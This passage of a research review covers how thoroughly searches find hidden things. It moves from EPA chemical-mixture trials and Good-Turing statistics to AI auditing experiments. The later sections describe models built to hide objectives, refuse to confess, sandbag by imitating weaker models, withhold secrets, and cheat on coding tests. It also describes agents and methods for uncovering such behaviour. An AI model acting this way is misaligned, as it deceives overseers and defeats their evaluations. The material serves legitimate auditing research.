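The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took up that request in its Non-Targeted Analysis Collaborative Trial, or ENTACT. *EPA’s non-targeted analysis collaborative trial (ENTACT)* (Ulrich, Sobus and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The EPA made ten mixtures, each containing 95 to 365 substances, from 1,269 substances in its collection. It also supplied extracts of house dust, human blood serum and silicone bands that had absorbed chemicals from outdoor air, both as they were and with one of the mixtures added. Nearly 30 laboratories enrolled. They first reported what they found without knowing the contents, then were told the contents and re-examined their data.

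Conditions were better than in ordinary work because the mixtures contained no mud or blood to interfere, and for eight of the ten mixtures, the EPA had chosen mostly substances that suit the usual instruments. Even so, the first reports on a mixture of 95 substances ranged from 48 to 1,298 entries. These counts include both correct and wrong entries, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories. The longer reports probably listed some substances several times and included impurities that really were in the mixture.

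Two laboratories had already published detailed checks of their results against the answers. Together they used three methods: gas chromatography, liquid chromatography with molecules given a positive charge, and liquid chromatography with molecules given a negative charge. They correctly identified 1,074 of the 1,269 substances with at least one method and missed 195 (15.4%). Only 37 substances (about 3%) showed up with all three methods, while 575 showed up with just one. A laboratory using a single method would have missed far more than 15.4%.

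One of the two was the EPA's own laboratory. Sobus, Grossman and colleagues (2019) report its recall, the share of added substances that it found, in *Using prepared mixtures of ToxCast chemicals to evaluate non-targeted analysis (NTA) method*. The table shows five of the ten mixtures. The last column counts the substances that the chemists could match to a signal once they knew what to look for.

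| Mixture | Substances added | Identified blind | Matched once contents were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 502 | 95 | 46% | 61% |
| 505 | 365 | 43% | 62% |
| 507 (over half isomers) | 95 | 19% | 20% |
| 500, first run | 95 | 13% | 20% |
| 500, second run | 95 | 37% | 56% |
| 508 (over half isomers), first run | 364 | 5% | 9% |
| 508, second run | 364 | 22% | 29% |

The gap between the last two columns represents substances that the instrument recorded but the blind search failed to identify. *In silico MS/MS spectra for identifying unknowns* reports that 44% of the added substances across all ten mixtures passed the laboratory's review.

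The low first results for mixtures 500 and 508 show how a quality check can miss a problem. The laboratory had analysed these two last, and Sobus and colleagues think the instrument had become dirty. Every sample contained eleven tracers, labelled compounds added to show whether the instrument was working. All eleven were detected every time, with only a modest loss of signal and accuracy. A chemist who checked only whether the tracers were present would have noticed nothing wrong, even though the search was finding perhaps a third of what it found in the second run. The tracers, which served as positive controls, were easier to detect than many of the compounds the chemists were looking for. The second run also used a different column and solvents, so dirt may not explain the whole difference.

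Two methods with the same recall can also miss different things. When the laboratory analysed mixture 502 again with the second column, it matched 58 of the 95 substances, as many as before, but it found ten new ones and missed ten that it had found the first time. Repeating the same method also gave inconsistent results. Some substances were in several mixtures, and the laboratory detected those it found at least once on only 62% of the possible occasions, or 75% if isomers are left out.

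Mixtures of known content are less useful for measuring false reports. In mixture 505, 2,179 signals remained after the software had removed unreliable ones, and the chemists could match only 13% of them to a substance the EPA had added. Some of the other 87% must have come from impurities, breakdown products or laboratory contamination rather than from errors, so someone would have had to identify them all to count the errors. Testers who search an AI model for a planted behaviour may face the same difficulty, since they may find a real oddity that nobody planted.

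The same mixture allowed a narrower check on false matches. It produced 366 signals that matched the mass of an added substance to within 15 parts per million. The chemists examined each one and accepted 78% as that substance. So about a fifth of the matches by mass were wrong or too doubtful to count, even with a short list of compounds that were certainly in the sample.

### What an empty result covers

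In principle, coverage is the number of compounds a search has identified divided by the number in the sample. Hulleman, Turkina and colleagues (2023) give this definition in *Critical Assessment of the Chemical Space Covered by LC–HRMS Non-Targeted Analysis* and add that nobody can calculate coverage for a real sample, because nobody knows how many compounds it contains.

Compounds can be lost while a sample is being prepared. To extract compounds from water, chemists often run it through a material that binds them, then wash them off with a solvent. About two-thirds of the 61 studies that Hulleman and colleagues reviewed did this. Only 29% of those added an acid or a base to the solvent, so in the rest, compounds that easily gain or lose a charge may have stayed stuck to the material. Many of the studies that analysed water also filtered it beforehand, which removes anything attached to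 particles.

Chemists lose other compounds during separation. Very water-soluble compounds pass quickly through an ordinary liquid chromatography column together, so software has trouble telling them apart, while gas chromatography works only for compounds that evaporate without breaking down. Lai, Koelmel and colleagues (2024), in *High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry for Human Exposomics*, cite a list of 299 commonly monitored pollutants, of which only about half suit liquid chromatography, and a survey in which just 16% of studies used both techniques.

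The last step is ionization, which gives molecules an electric charge. A mass spectrometer detects only charged particles, so a compound that doesn't take a charge leaves no signal, even at a high concentration. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about compounds that can get through all three steps.

Some chemists have tried to map that region for each method. A 2023 proposal called ChemSpace, which Lai and colleagues summarise, takes the compounds that might be of interest and filters them according to the method's steps. It sorts them into compounds the method could identify, compounds it could detect but not identify, and compounds it could not detect. When a laboratory reports that it found nothing, a compound that the method can detect but not identify may still be in the data as one of several thousand unnamed signals. If the method can't detect the compound, no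 later search of the data will find it.

Such a map can only be as accurate as the rules for what a method can detect, and the ENTACT results suggest that simple rules won't be enough. Ulrich and colleagues compared the substances the two laboratories found with those they missed, using molecular weight and eight predicted properties such as boiling point and solubility in water. The methods favoured different kinds of substance, but the missed substances fell within the same ranges as those found by only one method, so they were not simply unusually heavy or soluble. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that ionization partly explains the misses. Hulleman and colleagues likewise found little or no relation between a study's set-up and the range of compounds it identified.

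They also estimated coverage, using a NORMAN list of 55,793 chemicals that people have found in the environment or might find there as a substitute for the unknown total. The studies had identified about 2% of the list at confidence levels 1 and 2. Many of the listed chemicals were surely absent from the samples, so this doesn't mean that the studies missed 98% of what was there. The figure also leaves out every unlisted compound, which is what a non-target search is supposed to find. Lai and colleagues quote a different figure from the same review, that chemists could confidently identify roughly 5% of the signals detected in a sample. A search could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

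### What laboratories should report

No laboratory can state its true coverage, so guidance is mostly about reporting information that readers can use to judge it. NORMAN advises laboratories to search for known target compounds first, partly to see how well the method works, and to especially consider which compounds the method does not cover. It also advises them to run blanks for the sampling and laboratory steps and to give a confidence level for each identification. BP4NTA, the North American group that released ChemSpace, has proposed a tool for checking whether published studies report what they should.

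Laboratories differ in what they check and report. In the Danube trial, four of the 17 institutes that used liquid chromatography did not report how strong their signals were in the blank, although they were asked to on the form. Of the 41 water studies that Hulleman and colleagues reviewed, seven either took no step to stop microbes from altering the sample or did not mention one.

The field seems to have no agreed threshold for adequate coverage. Sobus and colleagues wrote in 2019 that non-target studies had no standard methods, quality checks or acceptance criteria, and NORMAN's members concluded in 2023 that it was still too early for a standard procedure. A laboratory could promise to find, say, 80% of a chosen set of added compounds, and a regulator could check that. But the result would indicate how well the laboratory finds other compounds only to the extent that they behave like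 the chosen ones.

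## Statistical estimates of what a search has not found

Ecologists who survey a forest for species, like chemists who search a water sample, can't be sure they have found everything. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey of less than half a hectare of tropical rain forest, in which 102 ecologists spent 66 person-years sampling 129,494 insects and other arthropods from 6,144 species. The ecologists couldn't count the species they had missed, but they could estimate how many remained, because the pattern of what a search finds contains information about what it hasn't found.

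### What the rare finds indicate

If nearly every species in a sample has turned up many times, the ecologists have probably found most of what their nets can catch. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that happened not to turn up at all. Alan Turing made this idea exact while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the result in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

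$$\text{discovery probability} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of tests}}.$$

The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour not seen before. Suppose a team runs 10,000 tests on an AI model and finds 50 kinds of behaviour that each appeared only once. The estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so the team can expect about one new kind in the next 200 tests.

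If one of the 10,000 tests were removed at random, there would be a 50 in 10,000 chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next test has almost the same chance of being new if the tests are independent and all come from the same source, which is why the estimate works. This argument needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. Lee and Böhme (2024) report in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the estimate has a slight bias, which in this example is at most 0.02 percentage points. They also used a computer search to look for better formulas, but the ones it found still had about 80% of the wartime formula's mean squared error, so large improvements are hard to find.

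The 0.5% is a share of future tests, not a share of kinds. If each unseen kind had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a test, it would take 5,000 of them to add up to 0.5%.

### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers often use fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random inputs to another program and check for crashes. A crash proves that there is a fault. But if a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the tester still doesn't know whether the program has faults, just as an evaluator whose AI model passed every test doesn't know whether it has dangerous capabilities that the tests missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an insect and the program's response as its species. In the paper's main example, a species is a path, the route an input takes through the program's code.

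He ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The discovery probability was therefore about seven in a million, or one new path every 142,000 inputs, which AFL could try in about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and a new path would take about 15 minutes to find. The time since the last new path would have been misleading both times, since it was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

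Böhme also estimated the total number of paths from the numbers seen once and seen twice, but this estimate was less accurate. At 12 hours, it implied that AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Based on that later total, the share found at 12 hours would be about 91%. It is harder to estimate how many kinds remain than how likely the next test is to show a new one.

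No input crashed the program during the week. Böhme counts inputs that crash the program as kinds of their own. All of those kinds are still undiscovered, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the discovery probability, which was about one in 1.3 million after 24 hours.

Böhme cites a 1992 paper by John Rushby for an objection to this sort of extrapolation. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points and infer the rest because bridges respond smoothly to load, but software can work for one input and fail for a nearly identical one. Böhme replies that the newer statistics don't assume smoothness. I think the reply succeeds, but it leaves the estimate depending entirely on future inputs coming from the same process as past ones.

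The bound therefore covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and faults that the checking software can detect. If an input let an attacker take over the machine without crashing anything, the fuzzer would record an ordinary result. AFL also tries more variations on inputs that led to new paths, so the chance of generating a given input changes during a run. In trials on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates nevertheless became more accurate as testing continued.

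### What a clean set of tests still allows

Testers can use a simpler calculation when they are looking for one event that they can recognise. If the event has probability $p$ in each test, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if the event does not occur in $n$ tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$.

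If none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below one in 500. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no cases to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked.

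For libjpeg-turbo, the rule of three would put the crash rate after 24 hours below about one in 42 million. Böhme's Good-Turing estimate, one in 1.3 million, is much looser because it covers every new path, not only crashes. That also makes it more relevant to unlisted dangers, since it includes behaviour nobody named in advance, provided the testers can tell that it is different.

By the rule of three, if 3,000 independent tests show no sign of a harmful behaviour, its rate is probably below one in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the next step, multiplying the rate by the number of uses. If people use the model a million times a day, the clean result still allows up to 1,000 harmful events a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one event a day would require three million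 clean tests.

Kaur does the same calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all 520 probably has a failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would still have a 59% chance of passing them all, and at one in 10,000 it would have a 95% chance. Kaur doesn't dismiss such benchmarks, because they can still detect more common harms. If a harm occurs in 1% of tests, 299 independent tests are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

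### Estimating how many theorems a model could name

If someone repeatedly asks a language model to name theorems, it mostly repeats famous ones such as the Pythagorean theorem. Rarer theorems that it knows may not come up in hundreds of attempts. KnowSum, a method that Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, introduced, estimates how many are missing. (This team is not the one that wrote *The WMDP Benchmark*.)

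The researchers asked a model the same question many times. For theorems, they sent 30,000 queries that each asked for 20 names, and for diseases, 3,000 queries that each asked for 50. They checked each name against existing catalogues and discarded any they couldn't find. They then merged different names for the same thing and counted how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on. Finally, they used these counts to estimate how many new items would appear in $t$ times as many further queries.

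The classical formula for that step is $t n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$, where $n_s$ is the number of items seen exactly $s$ times. It works for short extrapolations. But the researchers used $t = 100$, at which the formula multiplies $n_2$ by 10,000 and $n_3$ by a million, so small accidents in the counts would swamp the answer. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version, which keeps only the first $k$ counts and shrinks their weights:

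$$\text{unseen items} \approx -\sum_{s=1}^{k} (-t)^s \, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right) n_s.$$

The probability in the middle is the chance of at least $s$ successes in $k$ tries, when each try succeeds with probability $1/(t+1)$. It falls quickly as $s$ rises, which offsets the growth of $t^s$. The researchers set $k$ to 6, 8 or 10, depending on which value best predicted held-out data.

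The study covered nine models that were current in 2024 or early 2025. The table gives the results for items with "theorem" in the name and for all human diseases. "Share" is the number named divided by the estimated total.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
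| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
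| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues find this reassuring, since GPT-4o learned from more text. Other estimates are hard to believe, such as that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems while a very small Llama model knows 1,331. It is more likely that Claude gave the same few answers more consistently. KnowSum therefore estimates how many names a particular prompt would eventually bring out, which may be far fewer than the model knows. The researchers' own checks support this interpretation, since the estimates rose when they gave clearer instructions, asked for more names at once or made the model's choice of words more random.

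According to the paper's summary, models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but the detailed results vary much more. For theorems, a wider set of mathematical concepts, diseases of particular body parts, and all diseases, the share ranges from 19% to 100%. Only 14 of these 36 results fall between 20% and 50%, and 21 are higher. In another experiment, which counted the medical topics that models covered when answering research questions, the share was 10–15%. The summary's range fits some of the tasks, but it is not a general rule that can be applied to a new model or subject.

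The long extrapolation is another reason for caution. To validate the method, the researchers hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, whereas the published totals rely on a hundredfold extrapolation. The researchers chose 100 because the estimates level off at around $t = 80$, but the formula itself produces this plateau, so it is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems. With $k = 8$, for example, each theorem seen once adds 7.6 to the estimate at $t = 80$ and 7.7 at $t = 100$, and can never add more than 8. The other weights level off in the same way.

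For finding unlisted dangers, KnowSum's biggest limitation is probably that it checks a model's answers against catalogues. The researchers looked up theorems on Wikipedia and two mathematical sites, and diseases in a database of 11,872 entries. A correct theorem that nobody had published would count as an error. KnowSum therefore estimates how many members of a known class remain unseen, which makes it more like suspect screening in chemistry than non-target screening. Checking a catalogue also confirms only that a name is real. Li and colleagues note that a model that knows a theorem's name may not understand the theorem. They leave to future work the problem of getting models to reveal knowledge that they rarely express.

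In one experiment, they dropped the catalogue. They asked models to invent dream jobs or uses for language models, then used software to group similar answers. Most models had shown about 23% of their estimated variety. But any fluent answer counted as valid, so nobody had to decide whether an unfamiliar one was true.

### Forecasting how often a known behaviour will appear

A test of a few thousand prompts may also miss a behaviour that the testers were looking for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, try to predict whether such a behaviour will appear once many more people use the model. They rely on the fact that a prompt the model refuses once may work on the thousandth attempt.

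For each prompt, the team measures the elicitation probability, the chance that one response shows the behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. The team found that the highest probability rises fairly regularly as the set grows. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it, so they can use 1,000 prompts, for example, to estimate how risky the worst of 100,000 will be.

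The method was tested on 100,000 model-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using small groups of requests to forecast results for larger ones. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all group sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close. The average error for those forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

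For most of these experiments, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is unrealistic. In a smaller test, they sampled many complete answers and checked each for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes much more compute, which later work tries to reduce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers so that they appear more often, then corrects for the steering when estimating how common they are in the original model.

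Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, though they expect longer forecasts to work. They also assume that future users will write the same sort of prompts as the testers, which attackers who adapt to the model won't do. The method can predict that a listed danger will appear after release even if testing didn't find it, but it can't reveal an unlisted one, because someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

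### What a generator cannot reach

Testers who want to find unlisted behaviours may have an AI system generate the tests. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study a mathematical model of a related process, in which an AI system proposes candidates such as proofs or molecules, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. The paper is about scientific discovery, not safety testing, but several of its results require only a generator and a checker.

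They show that the Good-Turing estimate describes the current batch of candidates, not the whole search. If every candidate in a batch is different, the estimate is very high, even if earlier batches contained all of them or the checker should reject most of them. The estimated discovery probability can therefore be high because the generator produces varied candidates, even if it is no longer finding anything.

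A low estimate of what remains unfound doesn't guarantee that the search has found everything. If the generator has no chance of producing some candidate, and retraining doesn't widen its range, the search will never find that candidate however long it runs. In practice, a very small chance is almost as bad. Chemists can miss compounds that take no electric charge for the same reason. Avestimehr and colleagues also show how retraining can narrow the range. If the system keeps favouring what it has already found, its chance of producing anything else can shrink exponentially. They suggest keeping the generator close to its original version, which prevents this shrinking but doesn't extend the range beyond what the original could reach. People can sometimes widen the range by suggesting new directions.

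False alarms become a greater problem as a search goes on. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of those. Suppose also that one in 1,000 candidates is a genuine new discovery and the checker accepts 90% of these discoveries. Then about 85% of the apparent discoveries are false. If genuine discoveries become ten times rarer, the figure rises to 98%, even though the checker is just as accurate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

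Later discoveries also take more attempts. If a few candidates are very common and the rest get rarer according to a power law with exponent $\alpha$ above 1, finding $D$ different ones takes a number of attempts proportional to $D^\alpha$. With an exponent of 2, ten times as many discoveries need about a hundred times as many attempts. Avestimehr and colleagues stress that real searches may follow a different pattern.

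### Where the assumptions fail

A set of AI tests often contains fewer independent trials than prompts. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family are only slightly correlated (0.1), the set is equivalent to about 29% as many independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150. The reduction is even larger in skilled human testing, where an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one independent trial.

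The estimates also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate on another unless someone can justify applying the result to both. Real attacks may resemble the benchmark prompts more than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

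The Good-Turing estimate is also harder to apply to language models than to programs, because paths through a program are clearly distinct, while testers must decide when two of a model's answers are of the same kind. If they treat every differently worded answer as a new kind, nearly all of 10,000 answers will be unique and the discovery probability will be close to 100%. If they sort the same answers into "harmful" and "harmless", it will probably be close to zero. Neither figure is wrong, but the estimate would be useful only if the categories separated the dangers from everything else, and nobody knows how to do that for unlisted dangers.

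Even with perfect sorting, the estimate measures how often new kinds of behaviour appear, not how dangerous they are. Suppose a model has one dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and everything else it does is common. A set of 10,000 tests would miss that behaviour about 90% of the time. No kind would then have been seen only once, so the estimated discovery probability would be zero. That estimate would be wrong by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but at a million uses a day, the behaviour would occur about ten times a day.

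## Experiments in which something is hidden in a model for testers to find

Statistical estimates reveal little about behaviour that testers would fail to recognise. To measure how often testers recognise something they weren't told about, researchers can train it into a model, keep it secret and score whether the testers find it. The design resembles the EPA's trial with mixtures of known content. Researchers usually plant a behaviour, such as flattering every user, but some have planted a fact or hidden an ability.

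A model with a planted behaviour is the kind of positive control that Kaur asks for. Testers also need to know how often a procedure raises a false alarm on a model with nothing to find, but far fewer experiments measure this.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that grades answers in place of people. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws and trained it to conceal this. The finished model tended to do whatever the documents said would earn high scores, whether or not users wanted it.

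Four teams who knew none of this searched the model for anything concerning. The three that could study the model's internal activity and its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included examining internal features, searching the training data, and using prompts that took the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Access probably explains much of the difference, though with four teams it is hard to separate access from skill. The training data was also unusually informative because it described the graders' flaws outright, whereas a trait that a model picks up by accident would seldom be explained in its training data.

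People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes giving the same model to an investigator agent, an AI system that autonomously questions and examines another model. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

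A second agent held hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to pick them out by reading many suspicious-looking transcripts.

### AuditBench

One test model is a poor basis for general conclusions, because a tool may work only on models trained in a particular way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four ways. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

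The team trained half of the models on example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. It trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents per behaviour, describing tests in which researchers had noticed it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made it too easy to find. The team therefore trained them not to confess, by showing them answers that did not reveal it and, in some cases, also penalising confessions.

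The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. The team ran it 16 times on every model in every configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. At the end of each run the agent listed ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

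| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Free continuation of plain text, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent supplies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
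| Transcripts from a fixed set of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The averages combine very different results for different models. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but in only about 31% on those that had learned it from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that plain-text continuation suits the models trained on documents because it matches the form of their training data. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and then been penalised for confessing. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best imitates how a future model might acquire a bad trait, so neither 85% nor 31% can be used as the expected success rate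 of a real audit.

By chatting alone, the agent could find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but it did much worse on behaviours that depend on context. For example, it rarely discovered by chatting that a model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that had the model write messages as a user produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. On models with the milder training against confession, the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs in one group and 14 of 16 in the other. The agent had no list that would have suggested this comparison, so the case is fairly close to what chemists do when they start from an unexplained signal.

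### Why good tools often failed to help

The transcripts in the table came from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that expands short scenarios into long conversations with a model. A judge model then scores how concerning or bizarre each conversation is. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios on every test model and gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring conversations.

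Petri's summaries helped the agent find some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs it identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withhold information because they care strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and they weren't designed to cover every kind of bad behaviour. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the chat-only agents almost never raised. A fixed set of scenarios can therefore lead an agent away from more useful questions it would otherwise have asked.

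The tool that adjusted models towards honesty did more damage, because the adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

The agent missed or misunderstood good evidence from some of its tools. It never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model, though the same technique produced the best result in the study with the helper. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A tool that reads internal features pointed correctly to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for eagerness to please.

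Confirming a suspicion is much easier than forming the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. That seems likely, given how much more capable the best models of late 2026 are than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the published results don't show how much it has narrowed.

### Searching for hidden knowledge

All fourteen AuditBench behaviours are propensities, not dangerous capabilities or hazardous knowledge. The nearest work on knowledge is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which used models with harmless secrets planted in them. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal what the instruction said. A third gave advice that assumed the user was a man, or a woman, while denying any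 knowledge of the user's gender.

A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. It did best when it was shown the secretive model's continuations of text that someone else had begun, succeeding over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. It did less well on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word.

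Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its internal activity may then contain no trace of the secret. To find hazardous knowledge with these tools, an examiner still needs a prompt that makes the model use that knowledge.

The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options, so a blind guess would be right half the time. This makes the test closer to suspect screening in chemistry than to non-target screening.

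*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests similar methods on Chinese models that withhold censored information, so the hidden knowledge is real rather than planted for the experiment. The researchers still have to know what the models are withholding before they can score the answers.

### Searching for hidden abilities

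In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A little extra training usually recovered the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

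When the team had no good examples, it rewarded the model for correct answers instead. This training also often worked, but it did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were hardly any correct answers to reward.

Training a model on one locked subject also unlocked others, including some locked with different passwords, so a tester might unlock an ability without having looked for it. But this worked much less well when the training examples came from a subject that was never locked. The tester would therefore first have to find one of the hidden abilities, and would then need a test that showed the others had appeared.

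In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately hiding their true ability in tests, and a second team had to say which. The harder one to catch, Cedar, had been trained to reproduce the answers of a real, weaker model, including how likely that model was to choose each word. In the first round, after up to 160 hours of work, the second team put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25% and recommended it as the only one of the five fit for release. Mahran's argument about perfect imitation is theoretical, but Cedar shows that even a rough imitation can mislead testers.

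In the second round, the searchers could train the models. A single worked example raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the searchers identified it as sandbagging. Later analysis showed that, for both sandbagging models, one example from a test on which the model was underperforming restored full performance. Examples from other tests did not help, which fits the limit that Greenblatt and colleagues found.

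These successes may be partly due to how weakly researchers hid the ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the password lock with a second kind of training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made a model resistant to clever prompting on programming tasks, but that further training still recovered the ability.

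Finke and colleagues argued in October 2026 that recovering an ability from an easy test model shows little about the recovery method. They want a test model to underperform only where its overseer wouldn't notice, to keep underperforming under pressure, and to retain the knowledge it withholds. Their own model searches computer code for security flaws. It reports the flaws that a weaker model would also catch and omits the harder ones.

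The unmodified model found 71% of the hard flaws. A password-locked version reported 39% when an agent questioned it for ten rounds, and two steps of training on a weaker model's answers raised that to 61%. The new model reported none under questioning and 8% after the same training. It also resisted three methods that its training had not covered. But 512 steps of training on unrelated conversations largely undid the hiding, and Finke and colleagues expect stronger methods to succeed. The model also writes the correct answer in its private reasoning, so an examiner who could read that reasoning would have found it.

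### Wrong guesses and false alarms

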